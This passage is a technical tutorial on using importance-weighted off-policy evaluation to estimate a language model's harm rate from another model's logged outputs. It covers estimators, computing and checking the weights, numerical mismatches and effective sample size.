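# Diagnosing unreliable importance-weighted estimates in off-policy safety evaluation

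## Estimating one model's harm rate from another model's outputs

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one decision-making system to estimate how another would perform. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one. Safety evaluators use off-policy evaluation when they want to know how often a model would produce harmful output, but the outputs they have already judged came from another model. The standard method is importance weighting, which weights each output by how much more or less likely the model of interest is to produce it than the model that generated it. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong, and most of the work is in checking whether it is.

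An evaluator has 10,000 responses from model A, one to each of 10,000 user prompts, and a judge (a person or a classifier) has marked each response harmful or harmless. Model B is about to replace A, and the evaluator wants to know B's harm rate, which is the probability that the judge marks B's response harmful, averaged over the same prompts. The fraction of logged responses marked harmful gives only A's harm rate. B is called the target model, or the evaluation policy in reinforcement learning. A is called the logging model or behaviour policy, and statisticians call it a proposal when it is built for this purpose.

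### The identity and the two estimates

Fix one prompt. Write A(y) and B(y) for the probabilities that the two models produce response y, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge marks y harmful and 0 if not. B's harm rate on this prompt is the sum of B(y) · h(y) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by A(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ B(y) · h(y) = Σ A(y) · (B(y) / A(y)) · h(y)

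The left side averages h over responses from B, which the evaluator does not have. The right side averages (B(y) / A(y)) · h(y) over the responses from A that the evaluator does have. The ratio w(y) = B(y) / A(y) is the importance weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) goes through the same steps for a harm judge with two verdicts.

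With n logged responses, weights w₁ to wₙ and verdicts h₁ to hₙ, there are two common ways to turn the identity into a number:

ordinary estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / n

self-normalized estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The ordinary estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the logging equals B's harm rate. It can exceed 100%, because the weights in a particular sample need not average to one. The self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 100% and needs only the relative sizes of the weights, but it has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*).

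To see how the weights work, suppose that all 10,000 prompts are the same question, only three responses to it exist, and the response frequencies in A's logs exactly match A's probabilities.

| Response | Probability under A | Probability under B | Weight | Count in A's logs | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 7,000 | 8,400 |
| Harmless general answer | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
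| Harmful instructions | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 |

A's harm rate is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. After weighting, the harmful responses count for 200 out of 10,000, or 2%, which is B's harm rate. The ordinary and self-normalized estimates agree here because the weights sum to exactly 10,000. The counts in real logs would differ slightly from these. For example, with 6,950 refusals, 2,000 general answers and 1,050 harmful ones, the ordinary estimate is 2.10% and the self-normalized estimate is 2.11%.

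Estimating a more harmful model's harm rate from a safer model's logs is harder than the reverse. When B's logs are used to estimate A's harm rate, the 200 harmful responses in them each have a weight of 5 and together count as 1,000, so the estimate is again correct. But it now depends on 200 harmful responses, and each one that chance adds or removes changes the estimate five times as much as it would in an unweighted count.

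### What has to hold

The identity divides by A(y), so A must be able to produce the relevant responses that B can produce. Owen (2018) points out in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that the ordinary estimate requires this only for responses with a nonzero outcome, which here are the harmful ones. The self-normalized estimate requires it for every response B can produce, including harmless ones. In the three-response case, if A never refused, and gave the general answer two thirds of the time and the harmful one otherwise, the ordinary estimate would still converge to 2%. The self-normalized estimate would converge to 12.5%, because its denominator would omit the 84% of B's probability that lies on refusals.

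The evaluator must also know both models' probabilities for every logged response. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so anyone who can run both models and read those probabilities can compute the weights, but many people can't. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) observes that users who reach a model through a commercial interface often get no probabilities, and that even estimated ratios become unstable over long responses. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) fitted classifiers to the logs to recover the logging system's probabilities, and any error in those classifiers passes into the weights. Self-normalization removes an error only if the error multiplies every weight by the same factor, so errors that vary from prompt to prompt remain.

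The prompts must also stay the same, because the weights correct only for a change of model. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from roughly one in a million to 19% under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. B's harm rate on last month's prompts is therefore a poor guide to its rate on other kinds of prompts. The problem is worse in conversations of several turns, because the user's next message depends on the model's previous response. For this reason, the health-coaching researchers treated each turn as a separate decision and did not claim to have an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

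Finally, the judge must apply the same standard to both models' responses, because changing the threshold at which a classifier's score counts as harmful changes the quantity being estimated. Weighting also does not correct the judge's mistakes, so if B tends to produce a kind of harm that the judge misses, even a perfectly weighted estimate will miss it.

### Old logs and purpose-built logging models

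In the running case, the evaluator reuses labeled outputs already on file from A, a model built to serve users. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another, since human feedback is costly. They measured whether a model's first choice matched the one people preferred, rather than harm, but the weighted estimator is the same. They proved that it is unbiased and identified its main weakness as high variance when the two models differ greatly. An evaluator who reuses logs can do little to reduce that difference.

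The other use is measuring a rare harm in the target model, B. The evaluator alters B so that it misbehaves more often, samples from the altered model, and uses the weights to estimate the unaltered model's harm rate. Angell and colleagues did this by shifting the model's internal activations, and report estimating harm rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the unaltered model would contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

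If an altered model is harmful half the time and B once in 10,000, a harmful response carries an average weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is a sum of many small contributions. With reused logs, if B is the more harmful model, harmful responses are rare in the logs and carry large weights. Owen shows that for a rare event, a well-chosen logging model can in principle reduce the variance of the ordinary estimate to zero, but the variance of the self-normalized estimate cannot go below a positive minimum because that estimate also requires sampling the harmless responses well. Angell and colleagues therefore use the ordinary estimate. The self-normalized estimate is a common choice with reused logs, and the health-coaching study used it for its main objective.

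### When anyone needs weights

The obvious alternative is to run B on the 10,000 prompts and judge its outputs. Researchers developed off-policy evaluation for problems where nobody could run the target policy. With language models, however, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) notes that generating text is cheap compared with getting good labels.

OpenAI samples new responses in this way before releases. *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations, replacing the older model's response with one generated by the candidate model, and counting the undesired behaviour. After release, the company can repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast. OpenAI has also tried the procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users volunteered. Neither use involves importance weights. Plain sampling is also precise enough at ordinary harm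 rates. By Owen's rule, the number of samples needed for a standard error of one tenth of the true rate is about 100 divided by that rate, so the 10,000 prompts are enough for a harm rate of 1%.

Fresh sampling should therefore be the default, and evaluators should use importance weights only when they have a specific reason. One such reason is the cost of labels. If physicians or security specialists gave the verdicts in the logs, 10,000 new ones may be too expensive. Xiang and colleagues work in this setting, where they can sample freely from the new model but have human labels only for an older model's outputs. Even then, an evaluator can avoid weighting by calibrating a cheap automatic judge against a small set of expert labels and applying it to fresh responses from B. Landesberg and Narayan recommend this after testing both approaches.

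Sometimes the missing outcome cannot be obtained on any budget. Logs can record whether a user was satisfied or followed the advice only for the response that user received, because nobody can also show the same person B's response at the same moment. The health-coaching logs have this limitation.

Another reason to use a different model's outputs is that harmful responses can be rare. By Owen's rule, estimating a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million plain samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say about a million are needed, which would yield about ten harmful responses and a standard error of about a third of the rate. Such low rates still matter because, in a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands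 of times daily. Small samples can be badly misleading here. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took a single response to each, always choosing the likeliest next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response, but 74% got at least one within 10,000 random samples. One remedy is a purpose-built logging model. Liu and colleagues offer another that samples only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals, copy the unfinished responses that look likely to turn harmful, discard some of the others, and adjust the calculation to keep the estimate unbiased.

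The last reason is that running B may itself be dangerous. An agent that can move money or delete files can do real harm during the test. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this case, where the target must not be run in its real environment. It uses a learned simulator of that environment for the target to act in, again without explicit weights.

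### Why a failed estimate can look sound

Suppose that B has one kind of harmful response, which it gives once in 1,000 times, and that A gives it once in 100,000. The response's weight is 100, and every condition above holds. An evaluator with one set of 10,000 logs from A has about a 90% chance of finding no example, in which case the ordinary estimate and the standard error computed from the data are both zero. Each example that does appear adds 100/10,000, or 1%, to the estimate. This is ten times the true rate of 0.1%, so no set of 10,000 logs can give an estimate near the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the frequent zeros.

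This problem is general because an importance-weighted estimate and its standard error come from the same sample, so a response missing from one is missing from the other. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) demonstrate this in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. They reweighted the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity whose true value is exactly 1. With up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, but comparison with the true value showed that this was misleading. They also proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which the estimated standard deviation will very probably have fallen below that tolerance. The sample size needed for accuracy has no such limit, and grows roughly as the exponential of the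 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the target distribution is from the logging one. Their bound on the first sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is an objection in principle, but the coin example shows that the check can also mislead in practice.

Checking for a few dominant weights can also miss the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a check on the share of the largest weight, then give an example where it fails. The logging distribution is uniform over a very large number of outcomes, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. A moderate sample will almost certainly miss that outcome, and every weight in it will equal one half. No weight dominates, and the self-normalized estimate weights the sample equally, as if it had been drawn from the target. The average weight does reveal this failure, because it is one half when it should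 be one. In the example of the 1-in-1,000 harm, though, the missing response would lower the average only from 1 to 0.999. That drop is smaller than the variation from chance alone, which is about 0.003 over 10,000 logs even with weights as mild as those in the three-response table.

A logging model built to be harmful is open to the same failure, and its output can look more reassuring. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that pushing a model towards an event can concentrate its probability on a few easily found versions of that event. The sample then contains many harmful outputs, but too few of the other harmful outputs that the target model produces just as readily. Evenly spread weights don't guarantee a reliable estimate either. Using real logs, Landesberg and Narayan found that a weighted estimate ranked pairs of models correctly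 only 47% of the time, no better than chance, even after they had evened out the weights enough to raise the effective sample size above 80% of the actual one. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted outputs that the sample is worth.

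## Computing the weights and testing that they are correct

An importance weight can also be wrong simply because one of the two probabilities in it is wrong. The sampler, the tokenizer and the serving program can each make the logged probability of a response differ from the probability with which it was sampled. An evaluator should rule out such errors first, because diagnostics computed from wrong weights mean little.

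### The scoring procedure

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text with integer ids. To compute the weights, the evaluator does the following:

1. While A generates, store the id of every token it produces, including the one that ends the response, and the log-probability with which A drew it. Store the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version too.
2. Give B the same prompt in B's own format, followed by the same response ids, and read off the log-probability that B assigns to each. B does not generate anything, so one pass scores the whole response.
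3. Subtract A's log-probability from B's at each token and add up the differences. The sum is the logarithm of the weight.
4. Subtract the largest log weight in the data from all of them, then exponentiate.

In symbols, where y₁, y₂, … are the response's tokens:

log w = Σₜ [log B(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log A(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

Logarithms are necessary because the raw probabilities are too small to store. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of about 0.4, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁸, which a standard 64-bit number rounds to zero. Subtracting the maximum log weight keeps the weights from becoming too large to store. This subtraction doesn't change the self-normalized estimate, but for the ordinary estimate the evaluator must multiply the result by the exponential of that maximum.

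The procedure assumes that A and B share a tokenizer. If they don't, A's token ids correspond to different tokens in B's vocabulary. Retokenizing the text with B's tokenizer and scoring the result gives only part of the text's probability under B, because B could also produce the same text through other token sequences.

### Sampling settings and token ids

Serving software usually changes a model's distribution before sampling from it. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. The weight must be calculated from the probability after these steps. By default, the widely used inference engine vLLM returns the probability before these changes, but its "processed" setting returns the adjusted values.

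Suppose A gives one token a probability of 0.2 and the only other token 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5, A draws the first token 5.9% of the time. Dividing by 0.2 instead of 0.059 makes that token's contribution to the weight 3.4 times too small. Top-p sampling causes the opposite error. If it keeps 99% of the probability at each step, using the unadjusted probabilities makes the weight of a 200-token response 7.5 times too large.

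An evaluator who can rerun A can recover the right probabilities by dividing the logits (the model's raw scores for each token) by the temperature and renormalizing over the tokens that the sampler kept. B's probabilities must likewise reflect its deployment settings. Recomputing the probabilities fully repairs a temperature mismatch but not a truncated distribution. At any positive temperature A can still produce every token, as the weights require, but with top-p sampling it can't. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) draw the same distinction between temperature and truncation for training in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*.

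Storing responses as text causes a different error. Several token sequences can spell the same text, so converting token ids to text and back may return different ids. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as the tokens H and AVING, which the tokenizer later splits into HAV and ING. The scorer then returns the probability of a sequence the model did not sample. Tool calls are especially prone to this because software parses them and writes them out again, which can change the spacing or repair invalid code. The rule in Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) is never to re-encode decoded text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has returned the original ids on request.

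### Numerical differences between sampler and scorer

Even with the right ids and settings, two programs running the same model give slightly different probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and programs built for fast generation use a different order from those built for training. The order can also change with the number of requests an engine handles at once. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most affected logit by 0.28 on average, and changed the most likely next token on 1.0% of prompts. Using the same engine to generate and score the text doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists, among the causes of variation, whether the engine processes a finished text in one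 pass, as a scorer does, or generates it token by token.

In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that these differences were tightly concentrated around zero for conventional models. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, had occasional large differences, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. The effect on a token's weight also depends on the token's probability. If the scorer gives a token probability p, and the two programs' log-odds for it differ by ε, the ratio of their probabilities is p + (1 − p)·e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.58 for one with p = 0.1. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of ε hardly varies with p, so most of the error is in the weights of unlikely tokens. A harmful response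 from a model that usually refuses must contain some unlikely tokens, so its weight is probably less accurate than a refusal's.

Engineers have removed much of this mismatch since 2025. One remedy is higher precision. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual 16-bit number format, BF16, with FP16, which stores a number's digits in ten bits instead of seven. This made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller with no loss of speed, whereas inference in 32-bit numbers was nearly three times slower. But FP16 covers a narrower range of values, which may cause overflows in very large models.

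Another remedy is batch-invariant inference, which fixes the order of additions so that other requests cannot affect the result. The company Thinking Machines identified varying load as the main reason repeated requests give different outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for the SGLang engine that was 34% slower than normal on average, compared with 61.5% for the original. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 distinct outputs without the new mode and one with it.

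That makes an engine's log-probabilities reproducible, but they may still differ from those of a separate scorer. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports bitwise-identical log-probabilities in an inference engine and a training program for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but with training 2.4 times slower. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, reduced the overhead to 25% on a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the match holds even when the two programs split the model across chips differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using bitwise-matched, batch-invariant software throughout training and inference with minimal overhead. Anyone who runs open models can now largely avoid numerical mismatch by accepting some loss of speed.

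### Hosted models, changing versions and missing responses

An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's interface has none of these controls. Microsoft notes in its documentation for an agent-training library that OpenAI's public interface returns log-probabilities but no token ids, so the evaluator has to guess how the text was split into tokens. The log-probabilities may also vary with the provider's load. Landesberg and Narayan got an effective sample size of 26% when they scored a model against itself, and they suspect causes of this kind. The evaluator can measure the variation by sending the same scoring request ten times at different hours. Averaging the results reduces random noise but doesn't remove a constant offset. If the variation or offset is large, the evaluator needs a copy of the model to run locally, or a method that doesn't use importance weights.

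The model served under a given name can change while responses are being logged. Some training systems, including the one in *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replace the weights in the middle of a response, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions. Log-probabilities stored at sampling time stay correct because each comes from the version that sampled the token. Rescoring the log with a single version gives wrong values for every token that another version sampled. If the stored values are missing, the evaluator needs version labels to choose the right model for rescoring. The evaluator should drop unlabeled responses if the versions changed at times unrelated to the content.

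Responses can also be missing from the log because of what they contained. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists filtering by reward and postponing long responses among the causes of mismatch in training. In safety evaluation, a moderation filter might delete harmful outputs before anyone logs them. The estimated harm rate would then be too low, even though every remaining weight would be correct.

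### How small errors accumulate

The log weight is a sum over tokens, so per-token errors add up. An error of δ in the same direction on every token multiplies the weight of a T-token response by e^(δT). If the errors are independent with standard deviation δ, their sum has a standard deviation of only δ√T.

| Error per token (δ) | Tokens (T) | Factor if all errors point one way | Typical factor if errors are independent |
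|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 7.4 | 1.05 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 22,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 |

Errors of both sizes occur in practice. Li and colleagues found that a trainer's and a sampler's log-probabilities differed by about 0.02 per token when the sampler ran the model in 8-bit numbers, and by less than 0.001 when it used BF16. On long responses, the 8-bit differences added up to 8.9, which is a factor of about 7,300 in probability. An evaluator who discarded the sampler's log-probabilities and rescored such responses at higher precision could get weights wrong by that factor.

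Self-normalization doesn't cancel a consistent per-token error when responses differ in length. Suppose that harmless responses have 50 tokens, harmful ones have 1,000, and every token carries an error of 0.001 in the same direction. The harmful responses' weights are then wrong by a factor of 2.6 relative to the others. A true harm rate of 2% would be estimated as 5.0% or 0.8%, depending on the direction of the error.

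### The identity test

To test the calculation, the evaluator uses the program that will score B to compute the probability of each logged response under A, then divides it by the probability recorded when A sampled the response. Every weight should be 1, and the weighted harm rate should equal the unweighted fraction of harmful responses, which is 10% in the running example.

The test works only with the probabilities recorded from the sampler. If the scorer computes both probabilities, their ratio is 1 even where the scorer's probability differs from the sampler's. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) makes this point about the ratio used in training.

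Without bitwise-matched software, the weights will not be exactly 1, but they should vary much less than B's weights do. The pattern of the differences helps locate the cause. Log weights that drift steadily away from zero as responses get longer suggest a difference in precision, temperature or model version. Very large differences on a few tokens suggest retokenization or, in a mixture-of-experts model, a different choice of subnetworks. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that had a probability of 1 in an inference engine and 0 in a training program running the same model.

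Passing the test with A doesn't show that B's scores are right, since B may have the wrong prompt format or the wrong version loaded. If B can be run safely, you can run the same test on a few hundred responses sampled from it. The test also passes when the log and the scorer both ignore the sampling settings, because the two sets of unadjusted probabilities agree. Counting how often a token is drawn can expose that mistake. In the temperature example, the token with a recorded probability of 0.2 would appear about 59 times in 1,000 draws instead of 200.

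### The mean-weight test

The expected value of B(y)/A(y) over A's responses is the total probability that B gives to the responses A can produce. If A can produce everything that B can, this total is 1. The average weight in the log should therefore lie within about two standard errors of 1, where the standard error is the weights' standard deviation divided by √n. With weights that vary as little as those in the three-response example, an average of 1.02 over 10,000 responses would point to a mistake. The test must use the unnormalized weights, because self-normalized weights always average 1.

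Unlike the identity test, this one can detect ignored sampling settings. In the temperature example, if B gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the unadjusted weights are 2 and 0.75, and their average over A's actual draws is 0.82.

The test is much weaker for long responses. Suppose that the differences between B's and A's log-probabilities vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.2. For 400-token responses, the log weights are then roughly normal with a standard deviation of 4. They have to average −8 for the weights to average 1, so a typical weight is about 0.0003. Half of the expected average comes from weights above roughly 3,000, but only about one response in 32,000 has a weight that large. About 73% of logs with 10,000 responses contain no such weight, and the average weight in those logs is expected to be about 0.5 even though every weight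 is correct. The standard error is usually too small as well. An average of 0.4 could therefore mean a mistake in the calculation or just the usual absence of the largest weights.

A high average is better evidence of a mistake. Weights cannot be negative, so if they are correct, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of their average reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever their distribution. The evaluator can also test single tokens. When A samples the next token given the text so far, the ratio of B's probability for that token to A's has an expected value of 1. These ratios usually vary far less than their product, and averaging them separately for each position in the response can show where an error starts.

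### Agents and conversations of several turns

An agent's transcript includes text that neither model wrote, such as user messages and the results of tool calls. Take a user message u, a first response y₁, a tool result r and a second response y₂. With A running, the probability of this transcript is

P(u) · A(y₁ | u) · P(r | u, y₁) · A(y₂ | u, y₁, r)

Running B instead of A changes only the factors for the two model responses. The factors for the user's message and the reply, P(u) and P(r | u, y₁), are the same in both products and cancel in the ratio, so the evaluator sums log-probability differences only over the tokens that the model wrote. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* likewise labels user messages and tool responses as independent of the model. Users may still react to what the model wrote, because the factors cancel as long as the same transcript would get the same reply with the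 same probability whichever model was running. A weight for the whole conversation can therefore correct for users' reactions, which separate weights for each turn cannot. But twenty responses of 300 tokens make a product of 6,000 factors, and an error of +0.001 in every token's log-probability difference would multiply the weight by about 400.

The cancellation fails if replies depend on something outside the transcript that differs between the models. For example, users may see the model's name or give up on a slower model. The cancellation also fails if a tool calls the model under test, or if that model plays the simulated user. The text it writes in those roles is model output, so its tokens belong in the weight.

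Importance weights are also harder to compute when agents edit their own history. Many agents replace old turns with a summary when the conversation gets too long, delete earlier reasoning, or pass on only a summary of a subagent's work. The model then continues from a context that it never produced as one sequence, and Hugging Face considers the importance ratio undefined for such a transcript. An evaluator who has logged the exact input and output of every model call, including the calls that wrote the summaries, can still compute a ratio for each call given its actual input and multiply the ratios. An evaluator who has only the edited transcript can do what Hugging Face recommends for training and treat everything up to the last edit as a fixed prompt. This estimates the harm rate B would have if it took over from A at that point.

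## Effective sample size: how few outputs carry the estimate

Even with correct weights, an estimate from 10,000 outputs may depend on only a few of them. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single output has all the weight. In the three-response example, the weights of A's 10,000 outputs sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 11,100, so the ESS is 9,009 and the ESS fraction is 90%. Using B's logs to estimate A's harm rate gives an ESS of 7,304. Much lower values are common. Owen estimates the chance that a software project takes more than 70 days when the time for each task is random. The first sampling distribution gave an ESS of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, and one draw had 43% of the weight.

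### From survey weights to importance weights

The idea of effective sample size comes from survey research. In 1965 Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" for the variance of an estimate under a complex survey design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, describe a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another. A survey interviews 1,000 people in each region, so people in the larger region need four times the weight. The design effect for the national average is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews give the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,471.

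The formula is exact if the weights are fixed numbers and the outcomes are independent with the same variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is then σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², which is σ²/ESS. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) justifies Kish's formula with a constant-variance model of this kind. Kish had in mind "haphazard" weights, which *Understanding Complex Design Features via Design Effect Models* defines as weights uncorrelated with the outcome. Importance weights differ because an output's text determines both its weight and whether it is harmful.

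Augustine Kong proposed the formula for self-normalized estimates in 1992. Kong's report leaves out the last steps of the argument, which Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, filled in. Kong defined the ESS as n times the ratio of two variances. One is the variance of a plain average over n outputs from the target, and the other is the variance of the self-normalized estimate from n logged outputs. Write μ for B's harm rate, and E_A and E_B for averages over A's and B's outputs. In condensed form, the derivation is:

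1. Ignore the bias of the self-normalized estimate.
2. Approximate its variance with a Taylor expansion, which gives E_A[w²(h − μ)²] / n. By the importance-weighting identity, this equals E_B[w(h − μ)²] / n.
3. Replace the average of the product by the product of the averages, E_B[w] · E_B[(h − μ)²].
4. The second factor is the variance of one verdict under B, so it cancels when the two variances are divided. This leaves ESS ≈ n / E_B[w] = n / (1 + Var_A(w)).
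5. Estimate the remaining average from the logged weights, which gives the formula above.

Step 3 is the doubtful step because it is exact only if the weight is uncorrelated with (h − μ)² among B's outputs. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that the error is not guaranteed to be small. Huang and colleagues, who apply ESS to training, state the condition as weak correlation.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the condition means that the average weight of B's harmful outputs, H, must equal the average weight of its harmless outputs, S, unless the harm rate μ is exactly one half. The ESS formula divides n by μH + (1 − μ)S, but step 2 implies that it should divide by (1 − μ)H + μS. When harm is rare, the ESS therefore depends mostly on the weights of harmless outputs, while the accuracy of the estimated harm rate depends mostly on the weights of harmful ones.

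In the three-response example, using A's logs to estimate B's harm rate gives harmful outputs a weight of 0.2. The ESS is 9,009, but the 10,000 logged outputs are worth about 45,800 outputs from B. Using B's logs to estimate A's harm rate gives harmful outputs a weight of 5. The ESS is then 7,304, but the log is worth only about 2,200 outputs from A. The ESS is therefore too high in the case where the target is more harmful than the logging model.

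Kish's full formula also multiplies the design effect by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of responses to each prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. The importance-sampling version omits this factor. With five responses to each of 2,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, an ESS of 9,009 falls to 3,003. The correction applies when the prompts are a sample from a larger population, such as a month of user traffic.

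### The effect of response length

Dividing the ESS by n and rearranging gives

ESS fraction = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This holds exactly for any set of weights. If A can produce everything that B can, the fraction converges to 1/(1 + χ²) as the log grows, as *MDNS* (2025) notes. Here χ² is the chi-square divergence of B from A, which is another name for the variance of the weights over A's outputs.

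If a response's token ratios are independent, its expected ESS fraction is the fraction for one token raised to the power of the number of tokens. If each token reduces the fraction by 1%, 37% remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

The same calculation connects ESS to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that the differences between B's and A's log-probabilities are independent from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over T tokens the log weight is then roughly normal with variance s² = 0.01T. Its mean has to be −s²/2 for the weights to average 1. For such a log-normal weight, E_A[w²] = exp(s²), so the expected ESS fraction is exp(−s²). The KL divergence of B from A is the average log weight over B's outputs. Moving from A's outputs to B's shifts the mean log weight from −s²/2 to +s²/2, so KL = s²/2 and

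expected ESS fraction = exp(−2 · KL)

For other distributions of weights, Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the fraction is at most exp(−KL).

| Tokens | Variance of log weight | KL | Expected ESS fraction | Expected ESS, 10,000 outputs | Typical computed ESS (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 3,679 | 3,700 |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.45 | 30 |

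Doubling the per-token difference has the same effect as making responses four times longer. In the example from the mean-weight test, where responses have 400 tokens and the per-token standard deviation is 0.2, the expected fraction is about one in nine million. The fraction may be even lower for real responses, because the token differences are often not independent. If B is consistently more formal than A, for example, the differences tend to have the same sign within a response, and the variance grows faster than the length.

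Physicists have a similar problem with large systems. According to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), early neural samplers could handle molecules with a few tens of atoms but not liquids or large biomolecules.

### Why the computed value is usually too high

The last column of the table estimates the ESS an evaluator would compute from a typical log. This agrees with the expected ESS for 100-token responses, but for 1,000-token responses it is about 30, while the expected ESS is 0.45. An evaluator could not compute a value of 0.45 from any log, because the formula never gives less than 1.

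The gap comes from outputs that are missing from the log. In the 1,000-token case, half of E_A[w²] comes from outputs with weights above 3.3 million, which A produces about once in eight billion responses. A log of 10,000 responses will not contain one, and an output that isn't in the log cannot lower the computed ESS. Missing outputs also affect the estimate itself, because the highest-weight outputs that together make up 1 in 10,000 of A's responses account for 29% of B's probability.

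If the variance of the weights is infinite, the true ESS is zero, but the computed value is still at least 1. Vehtari and colleagues show that the sample variance is then finite but keeps growing with the sample size. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the ESS fraction on the first 1,000 outputs with the fraction on all 10,000. If the fraction falls a lot, the log is probably still too small to contain the weights that matter.

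Computing the variance of the log weights also helps, because this variance depends much less on the few largest weights. In the 1,000-token case it would be close to 10, implying an ESS fraction of exp(−10), which would show that the computed ESS of 30 is far too high. This comparison assumes that the log weights stay normal far into the tail, so it gives only a rough warning.

Neither check helps if the logging model covers one part of the target's behaviour well and misses the rest. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) tested a target distribution with eight separate clusters and a sampler that matched one of them exactly. The ESS fraction was 98% to almost 100%, although the sampler missed 87% of the target's probability. Trained neural samplers that covered two of the eight clusters had ESS fractions of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. ESS is low when a sampler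 spreads its outputs too widely, but can be nearly perfect when the sampler is too narrow. With language models, the mean-weight test would catch an omission this large because the average weight would be about 0.13 instead of 1, but it would not catch the omission of a rare harm.

### How many outputs are enough

There are two main theoretical answers, one based on the chi-square divergence and the other on the KL divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews the first. For a bounded outcome such as a harm verdict, importance sampling is accurate if n is much larger than 1 + χ², or equivalently, if the expected ESS is much larger than 1.

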